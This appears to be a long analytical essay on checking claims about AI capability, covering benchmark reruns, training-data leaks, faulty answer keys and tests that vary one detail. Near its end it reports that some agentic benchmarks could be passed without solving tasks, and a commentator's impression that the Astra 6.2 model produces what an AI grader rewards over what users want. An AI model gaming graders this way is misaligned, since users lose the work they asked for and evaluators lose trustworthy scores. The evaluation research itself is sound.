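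Chen's statement may well have been accurate, since he mentioned the settings. But people who read "o3 scores 25%" in December and bought o3 in April got a different system. Epoch's rerun showed that the December score was a poor guide to the product, but it couldn't show whether the score was right, because the preview was no longer available to test.

Meta's Llama 4 raised a similar problem the same month. Meta had entered a version of the model tuned for conversation in a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The version the public could download was different. Forlini notes that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

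When Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on eight developers' models, none of the reported scores differed from its own by more than chance could explain, so the cases above don't show that companies' scores are usually wrong. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67%. The comparison could easily have missed inflation of two or three points, and six of the eight reported scores were slightly higher than Epoch's. GPQA Diamond is also a simple multiple-choice test with few settings to vary. Tests in which a model uses tools over many steps leave much more room for honest disagreement and for choosing settings that flatter the model.

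### When nobody can rerun it

Outside researchers cannot check some scores by rerunning the test. The company may not have released the model, like the internal one that found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, or it may have withdrawn or replaced the version it tested. In other cases the test is private, as with OpenAI's internal benchmarks for hallucination, design and data science.

An evaluator can still look for a public test of something similar. OpenAI's internal hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. The Next Web reports that on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. The two tests measure different things, so the second can't confirm the 4.2%, but the public result makes it more likely that Astra does hallucinate less than Sol. Without such a check, an evaluator can say only that the company reports an improvement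 on its own test.

Sometimes a company gives a trusted outsider access that the public doesn't have. For its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) got the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. In exchange, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the report.

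Outsiders can rerun only part of ARC-AGI-3. They can't get the semi-private games, but ARC Prize publishes its testing code, and anyone can sign up for a key and run a model on the 25 public games. Running all 25 would cost about $8,600 at the per-game cost of Astra's 99.9% run. ARC Prize expects public and semi-private scores to be within 15 points of each other, so a public score of 95% would support the published result, while a score of 60% would need explaining.

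## Checking the questions and the answer key

Rerunning a test can reproduce a wrong score, because the rerun uses the same questions and answer key. If questions leaked into a model's training data, its score will be too high. If the key contains wrong answers, a model gets no credit for solving those questions correctly, and its score will usually be too low. SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard test of AI programming for about 18 months, had both faults.

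### Why SWE-bench Verified lost credit

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was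 a test that required a detail missing from the bug report. In one task, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. Other tests checked for repairs that the description had omitted.

About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly earn. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the other 362.

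GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the bug report didn't clearly ask for, and the model's private reasoning included the software version that introduced it. A programmer who knew the project well might also have remembered the version, so this alone is weak evidence of a leak.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's model reproduced the changed line of code. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

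OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. It switched to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of leakage using the same questioning. The questioning proves that some tasks leaked, but OpenAI published no estimate of how many points the leaks added to scores.

### Ways to detect a leak

The most direct check is to search the training data for the questions. Developers can do this for their own models, but outsiders hardly ever can. Matches can also be misleading. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that when OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data in 2020, it flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. For the reading tests among them, however, the data contained the passages but not the questions about them.

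Outsiders mostly have to check the model's answers for signs of a leak. They can write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare the scores. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new questions, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. The comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard. Researchers can test this for school arithmetic by giving both sets to people, but doing so is much more difficult for research mathematics, where an expert may need days to solve a single problem.

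Another method compares a model's scores on questions published before its training data ends with its scores on questions published afterwards. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) applies it to the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. On the May 2025 exam, GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower than on the papers from 2019 to 2024, o3 4.7 points lower and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 points lower. The freely downloadable models did slightly better on the new exam, which suggests that the exam wasn't simply harder. But the 2025 set has only 190 questions. If a model gets about 80% right, the standard error is 2.9 points, so any one of these drops could be chance, and the results are consistent with either a small leak of questions into the training data or none.

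Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) applies the same idea in a new benchmark of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. As solutions appear, Epoch can drop the problems solved before a given model's training cut-off and compare models on the rest. However, the list will keep getting shorter, and developers don't always say exactly when a model's training data ends.

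Benchmark makers can also put a long random string of characters in every file as a marker. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and a model that recites it has almost certainly seen one of the files. BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022, carried such a string, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the benchmark had still accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. The method also fails when someone copies the questions to another site without the string. A model that can't recite the string may still have learned the answers.

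Statistical tests look for subtler traces. One of them, STAMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published wording of a question than to fresh rewordings of it. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports results for seven models in many languages. STAMP flagged 67.9% of the combinations of model and language on PAWS-X, a test of recognizing paraphrases, and 45.5% on MGSM, a translated set of school mathematics problems. On the translation benchmark Flores it flagged only 1.2%, although earlier methods based on matching text had flagged all seven models. STAMP's threshold should flag about 5% of clean combinations by chance, so 1.2% is no sign of a leak. Two reasonable methods therefore disagreed about Flores, and an evaluator who had run only one of them would have been too confident.

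A held-out test set avoids some of these problems, and a benchmark's makers can check whether a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones. But according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, private questions can still leak through copies in other datasets and through distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another. Small leaks are also hard to detect with a small private set. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has most of the solutions, but according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, 50 of the original 300 problems were held out. For a model that scores 88%, the standard error on 50 problems is 4.6 points, so a leak that raised the score by 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

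Contamination may be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported in November that it had risen sharply within a month and had reached base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions.

Keeping questions private also means that fewer people can find mistakes in them, though mistakes in published questions can go unnoticed too. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* says that the first public FrontierMath example contained a nonsensical formula, which apparently nobody reported until one reader noticed it. The problem's author thanked the reader, and Epoch fixed the formula.

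### The FrontierMath audit

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, it estimated that about 7% of the problems had errors. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem once, and a second review of a random sample had found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In October 2025, Epoch repeated the 7% estimate in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. It said it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be on the safe side.

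Epoch AI found more errors in January 2026. Its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to one problem in the hardest tier, including answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The statement of a public problem also contained a mistake. Several models had solved the problem as written, but were marked wrong because their answers didn't match the key.

Then Epoch AI used AI systems to help review the whole benchmark. On 11 May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right but waited for human reviewers before changing any scores. It released version 2 on 12 June. The counts below come from Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

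| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The final share was six times the original estimate. The early reviewers probably missed so many errors because checking one of these problems properly means solving it, which can take a specialist hours or days. By 2026, AI systems could solve many of them in far less time. Epoch counted errors of any kind in the 42%, and the list of changes doesn't separate wrong answers from faulty wording or grading programs, so the figure can't be read as the share of answers that were wrong.

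All scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarizes Epoch's posts. One would expect this if the errors had held every model back about equally. Digital Applied (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro got 19% on Tier 4 in version 1 and Claude Fable 5 got about 88% in version 2, but some of that difference comes from the repaired questions, so old and new scores can't be compared directly.

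The audit also changes how to read Epoch's October article. In well over a hundred runs by various models, Epoch found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, had been solved at least once. It then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and every attempt failed. Allowing for errors in 10% of problems, Epoch concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach of the models then available. Given the audit's 43% error rate, many of those problems may have been out of reach because their answer keys were wrong. The flawed problems and the unsolved ones won't match exactly, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a badly worded question.

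### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected from academics around the world. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published a review of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse checked 321 questions with its own AI agent and outside experts, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*. *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes the review's main finding that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. The literature supported about half of the answers, and whether it supported the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

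One question was which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The answer in the key was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid and that it isn't counted as terrestrial matter in the scientific literature.

FutureHouse blamed the way the organizers had chosen questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organizers' paper in *Nature*, explains that they accepted a question for human review only if leading models failed to answer it. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If a question's answer key is wrong, models will almost certainly "fail" it. Suppose that each attempt was a separate question and that 5% of them, or 3,500, had wrong keys. Nearly all of those would get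 through, making up about 27% of the 13,000. Human reviewers were supposed to catch them, but the instructions didn't require reviewers to check the reasoning fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

The organizers responded by commissioning their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. In a revised version of their paper that September, they reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, and said this was normal for such difficult material. They added that the rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they said was close to FutureHouse's method. Most of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from different ways of counting disagreement. The organizers are right that a disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong, but a question that divides experts doesn't meet the standard they had given reviewers, that every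 question should have an "objectively correct, univocal answer".

Later reviews found problems in other subjects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the entire exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain, often because the team lacked the expertise to settle them.

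Seven models that Zhai and colleagues tested gained between 8 and 12 points on the revised exam, with GPT-5.2 going from 33% to 43%. No model overtook another, so errors in the answer key had little effect on comparisons between models, as was also the case with FrontierMath. Such errors matter more for AGI claims, which compare a system with a fixed threshold or with people, because ten points could easily decide whether the system passes.

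### The highest honest score

If a share e of the questions has a key that rejects the correct answer, then even a perfect solver loses those points:

> highest honest score ≈ 1 − e

If 10% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. A model that scores 96% must have matched the key's wrong answer on more than half of the faulty questions. It could have learned the key, or it could have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions.

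The ceiling is only as reliable as the estimate of e. For the chemistry and biology part of Humanity's Last Exam, the ceiling is 71% using FutureHouse's figure and 82% using the organizers', so a score of 78% would look suspicious only if FutureHouse's figure were used. For version 1 of FrontierMath, an e of 42% would put the ceiling at 58%, but the true ceiling was probably higher because some of the errors didn't change which answer the key accepted.

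A more direct test of whether a model has learned the answer key uses only the questions whose keys have turned out to be wrong, because a model that works out its answers should hardly ever agree with those keys. Zhai and colleagues found that models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of questions the researchers later corrected. Some of those questions had faulty wording but a correct key, so the scores don't show that the models had learned the answers.

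Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4, so the calculation is mostly a check on the benchmark. If Astra worked out all 40 answers, at most one key can be wrong. If experts later find, say, four wrong keys, Astra must have matched at least three of them, and a leak would become a serious possibility. It would help if Epoch also published Astra's score on the problems that OpenAI hasn't seen.

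### Using AI to audit the tests

AI systems helped to find most of these errors, so some models are now helping to correct the benchmarks used to test them. If reviewers accept a model's answer whenever it disagrees with the key, the corrected benchmark will agree with the model more often, whether or not the model was right. Scores rose after the corrections to both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Good corrections would raise scores, but so would reviewers who trusted the models too much, so higher scores aren't evidence that an audit went well.

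The main safeguard is to use models to flag problems and have people decide. Epoch, for example, held back its new scores until human reviewers had finished. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, which builds its own models, had several models attempt each question eight times. An expert could recheck a question that strong models kept failing, but the team didn't treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was right. Two separate groups of experts then proposed corrections, and a third group chose between them.

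Models can also help identify faulty questions without access to the answer key. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty wording, the models' stated confidence in their answers rose by about 2 to 11 points. Unusually low confidence may therefore signal a badly worded question, though it can also mean the question is hard.

Audits tend to look only at questions that models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two errors in the answer key for a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions and none in two other exams. This method takes little effort and does find errors, but it can't find those that raise the models' scores.

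Such errors can be large. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues examined tests of AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which a reader quotes in the comments on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. They found that tau-bench counted some empty responses as successes, and that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without solving any tasks. An auditor should therefore also check a random sample of the answers the benchmark marked correct. Planting a few errors among questions known to be sound would show how many errors the AI reviewer misses and how often it flags a sound question.

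FrontierMath Erdős has no answer key. A model has to submit its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program checks every step. But this check doesn't show whether the Lean version of a problem matches what Erdős asked. AI systems translated 18 of the 68 problems for Epoch AI, which has reviewed the translations but is still looking for Lean experts to check them.

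## Looking for failures the benchmark does not show

A test can have sound questions, a correct answer key and a reproducible score, and still miss failures that appear when someone rewords a question or changes the setting. Most people cope with such small changes, so a system with abilities as broad as a human's should too. Outside evaluators therefore test systems with these changes, though they often have to start late. On the day Astra launched, Marcus complained that enthusiasts had got an early look at the model and sceptics hadn't.

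### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with two students. One passes a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, and the other knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. The paper argues that AI researchers usually look for shortcuts that could explain a good score but seldom look for obstacles that could explain a bad one.

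Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies AI and cognitive science, thinks evaluators should borrow methods from people who study babies and animals. She made the case in a December 2025 keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, and in an essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 found the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions, and Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

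A failure can mislead in the same way. Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it. Mitchell compares this to a 2024 experiment by Hu and Frank, in which several small language models assigned higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did badly when asked to judge which sentences were grammatical.

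Mitchell's main advice is to list the other strategies that could have produced a result, then run a control experiment that tells them apart. That experiment may also need controls. In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group pointed out that the climbing puppet had bounced only in the helping scene, and found that babies chose the puppet from whichever scene had the bouncing. The first group disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this kind of argument over what a result shows.

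Her own group found both kinds of error in the same AI models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 coloured-grid puzzles called ConceptARC, each about a simple idea such as inside and outside. The models had to give both the finished grid and the rule behind it. Given the grids as numbers and allowed to use coding tools, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76%, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

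In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. When the models received pictures instead, the scores understated rather than overstated how often they found the intended rule. o3 produced the correct grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%.

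The comparison with people is limited because they saw pictures, and nobody has checked whether people who saw numbers would use the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify roughly 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. When a model uses an unintended rule, which isn't necessarily a bad one, researchers have a reason to test it on new puzzles where that rule and the intended one give different answers.

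### Changing one detail

Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then supplied an invented alphabet that reordered some letters or used symbols instead. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but the method still works.

Changing a detail is also useful for testing common sense. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but only five of the 53 models in one test consistently got it right. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might say "drive" because it has taken the car into account or because it tends to say "drive" in general. Asking how to get to the car wash to buy a gift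 card distinguishes these explanations, because the car is no longer needed there.

Li and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark of 100 paired questions. The procedure was roughly:

1. Write an everyday question in which an unstated fact decides between two actions.
2. Change that fact, and as little else as possible, so that the other action becomes the right one. In one pair, the researchers replaced a couch with a lamp.
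3. Show both versions to people, and keep the pair only if at least four out of five agree on each answer.
4. Ask the model each version several times.
5. Compare how often it chooses the more cautious action, such as driving, in the two versions.

The resulting score is a difference between two shares:

> selectivity = share choosing the cautious action when it is needed − share choosing it when it is not

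A perfect solver scores 1. A model that always drives scores 0, even though it gets every question of the original kind right.

| | Cautious action when needed | Cautious action when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

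Claude Opus 4.6 answered every ordinary question correctly but ranked fourth of ten models on selectivity. All ten scored higher on the ordinary questions alone than on the pairs. The figure for people is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same people's answers to choose the questions.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models leaned towards each answer. Distance shouldn't matter, because the car has to be there, but it affected all seven. GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" at every distance, but it leaned only weakly towards walking even when the question was about getting coffee 10 metres away. This was largely why it got the car-wash question right, so an evaluator who asked only that question would have overrated it.

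### Apple's puzzles

Evaluators can also make a task harder in small steps, keeping the rules the same, to see where a system starts to fail. The best-known example is a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The researchers tested models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles:

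- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** make two rows of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

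A program checked every move, so the researchers could see where each solution first went wrong. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size.

On small puzzles, models without the extra reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning helped, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it usually had plenty of room for more. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

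The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen first objected that the models might have run out of tokens. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 8,191 for thirteen. At about 10 tokens per move, thirteen disks need some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Apple later dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks.

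But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit. He suggests that models stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites one whose output gave this reason. Apple's reply is more convincing here, because the first wrong move on eight-disk puzzles typically came at around move 40, and saving space doesn't explain a wrong move.

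Small errors can also add up. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve 73% of five-disk puzzles but only 8% of eight-disk puzzles, so its score can fall sharply without a sharp fall in ability. This probably explains only part of the collapse. A model that typically fails around move 40 has an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move, and at that rate it would solve fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so its error rate seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle.

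Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat that held three, which made them unsolvable. Apple had counted every failure on them against the models. It left these puzzles out of its revised paper, but noted that most models were already failing the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

The third objection was about tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. Apple replied that it already knew the answer and wanted to see whether the models understood the method, like a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand. It added that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. As with harnesses, whether to allow tools depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or a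 product that includes tools.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus supported Apple's paper but admitted that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. He answered that we invented computers to do such tedious work. That is a good reason to want better software, but it only weakly supports the claim that the models lack human-level intelligence.

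### What the retests found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer could no longer be the problem. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

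The River Crossing results were very different once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini easily took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. Apple had defended its River Crossing result by citing early failures at that size, but those failures don't generalize to all reasoning models.

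*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into tiny steps for separate model calls. The system solved a 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. Language models can therefore carry out the individual steps reliably enough when other software organizes the work. But a single model working alone usually fails beyond five or six disks, according to the same paper.

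Apple's finding still holds that the reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in long sequences of exact steps, even when they had the method, but its River Crossing result mostly doesn't. The four puzzles were always weak evidence for the broader conclusion that such models can't generalize, and a model that fails a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle may still be able to learn a new job. None of these experiments tested Astra, so anyone who wants to use the puzzles as evidence against it would need to run them again on Astra.

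### Reading 160 replays

In spring 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding tools compare it with each model's moves and written reasoning. The tools then looked for patterns across games, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize found three common kinds of error.

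The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out how to use it. By the sixth move of one game, Opus had found how to rotate a container and how to pour paint from it, but it never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

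A model could win a level without learning what it needed for the next one. In a game about mirrored movement, Opus understood the mirror correctly and passed the first level. On the second level, it discovered that the mirror line could move, but then turned to invented rules about punching holes.

Both models' official scores were close to zero, at 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus, but the replays show that they failed in different ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 generated more hypotheses, often including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them. Developers would probably need different fixes for the two problems, and users should expect different mistakes from each model.

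Some of that difference may come from the method. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate "analysis mode" that prompted it to describe its thinking more explicitly. A model prompted this way may list more possibilities than it otherwise would. ARC Prize didn't say how often each error occurred.

A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it chose its moves. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the stated rule matched the model's answer in over 90% of the cases they examined. Someone reading replays could similarly check how often a model's next moves follow its stated plan.

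### When a failure counts

Anyone who tries enough questions will find some that a model gets wrong, so evaluators need rules for deciding which failures are evidence against an AGI claim.

**The failure has to recur.** If a model gets a question wrong 2% of the time and 10,000 people try it, about 200 of them will get a wrong answer they can screenshot. An evaluator should ask the same question many times and also try reworded versions. A short run of successes doesn't prove much either, since a model that fails 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of passing 20 attempts in a row.

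**People have to avoid the failure under the same conditions.** *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Chaz Firestone's argument that people and machines often take the same test in different ways, so a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in ability. If people can use pencil and paper, the model should be able to keep notes.

**The failure has to persist under fair prompting.** A fair prompt can clarify the task or let the model reason before answering, but it can't give away the answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question with six different prompts, 20 times each. The model was never right when given only the question, but it was right 85% of the time when the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering.

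This suggests that Claude had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it without prompting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as one of three explanations for gaps between what models know and what they do. The others are that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the knowledge but the knowledge doesn't affect its actions. Most people don't need a prompt to remember the car, so needing one is still a weakness, though a smaller one than not knowing that a car wash requires a car.

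Jo's improvement also needs a control, because the prompt may simply have made Claude more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues found a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's score on ordinary questions by nine points but didn't improve its selectivity. Asking Claude the gift-card question with Jo's prompt would show whether that prompt had the same effect.

**The failure has to affect current models.** *The Carwash Test, Part II* reports that DeepSeek R1 failed the car-wash question in April 2026 and passed it in May. In the same May test, every GPT model failed with reasoning switched off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* describes a homemade game with ten rooms and three keys. Its author had been trying the game on new models since April, and Opus 5 solved it a few months later.

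The table applies these rules to the failures described above.

| Failure | Does it recur? | Do people avoid it? | Does it survive fair prompting? | Which models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the car wash | Yes, in many models | Mostly | Often not | Up to spring 2026 |
| Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, no tools | Yes | Many don't | Yes, even with the method supplied | 2025 |
| River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three | Yes | No, it's impossible | Not relevant | 2025 |
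| ConceptARC puzzles as pictures | Yes, in three models | Mostly | Partly; coding tools help o3 | 2025 |
| Errors in the ARC-AGI-3 replays | Yes, across games | Often, but many people also get stuck | Not tested | Spring 2026; Astra later did far better |

None of these examples passes all four tests as evidence against Astra. The car-wash question would be the easiest to try again, preferably along with the matching gift-card question.

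### Walsh's eight-year-old

Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He bet his hat that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he didn't specify a task, the conditions or a deadline.

Some early reports suggest that such tasks may be harder to find than expected. Epoch AI tested whether models could spot mistakes in assembled IKEA furniture from a photograph. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), Astra was right about 80% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model in November 2025. It was still too slow to help someone during assembly. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate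 Bridge from a picture. The result was very good after five rounds. This was one demonstration by an employee, but it makes drawing and handling objects less reliable examples of what Astra can't do.

The most promising evidence for Walsh concerns a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. Most of the feedback he had seen was negative, and Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with". Many eight-year-olds can follow a simple request, so this could be the kind of failure Walsh had in mind.

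But Mowshowitz was describing a general impression, without a fixed task or any comparison with children. He also thought the model was very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. If so, it may understand a request and still do something else because of how OpenAI trained it, which would annoy users just as much but wouldn't show a lack of understanding.

None of these reports settles the bet, because none compares Astra with eight-year-olds. The bet's wording also favours Walsh. Millions of people can look for a failure, and he can decide afterwards that the task was trivial, though Astra's defenders can just as easily dispute that.

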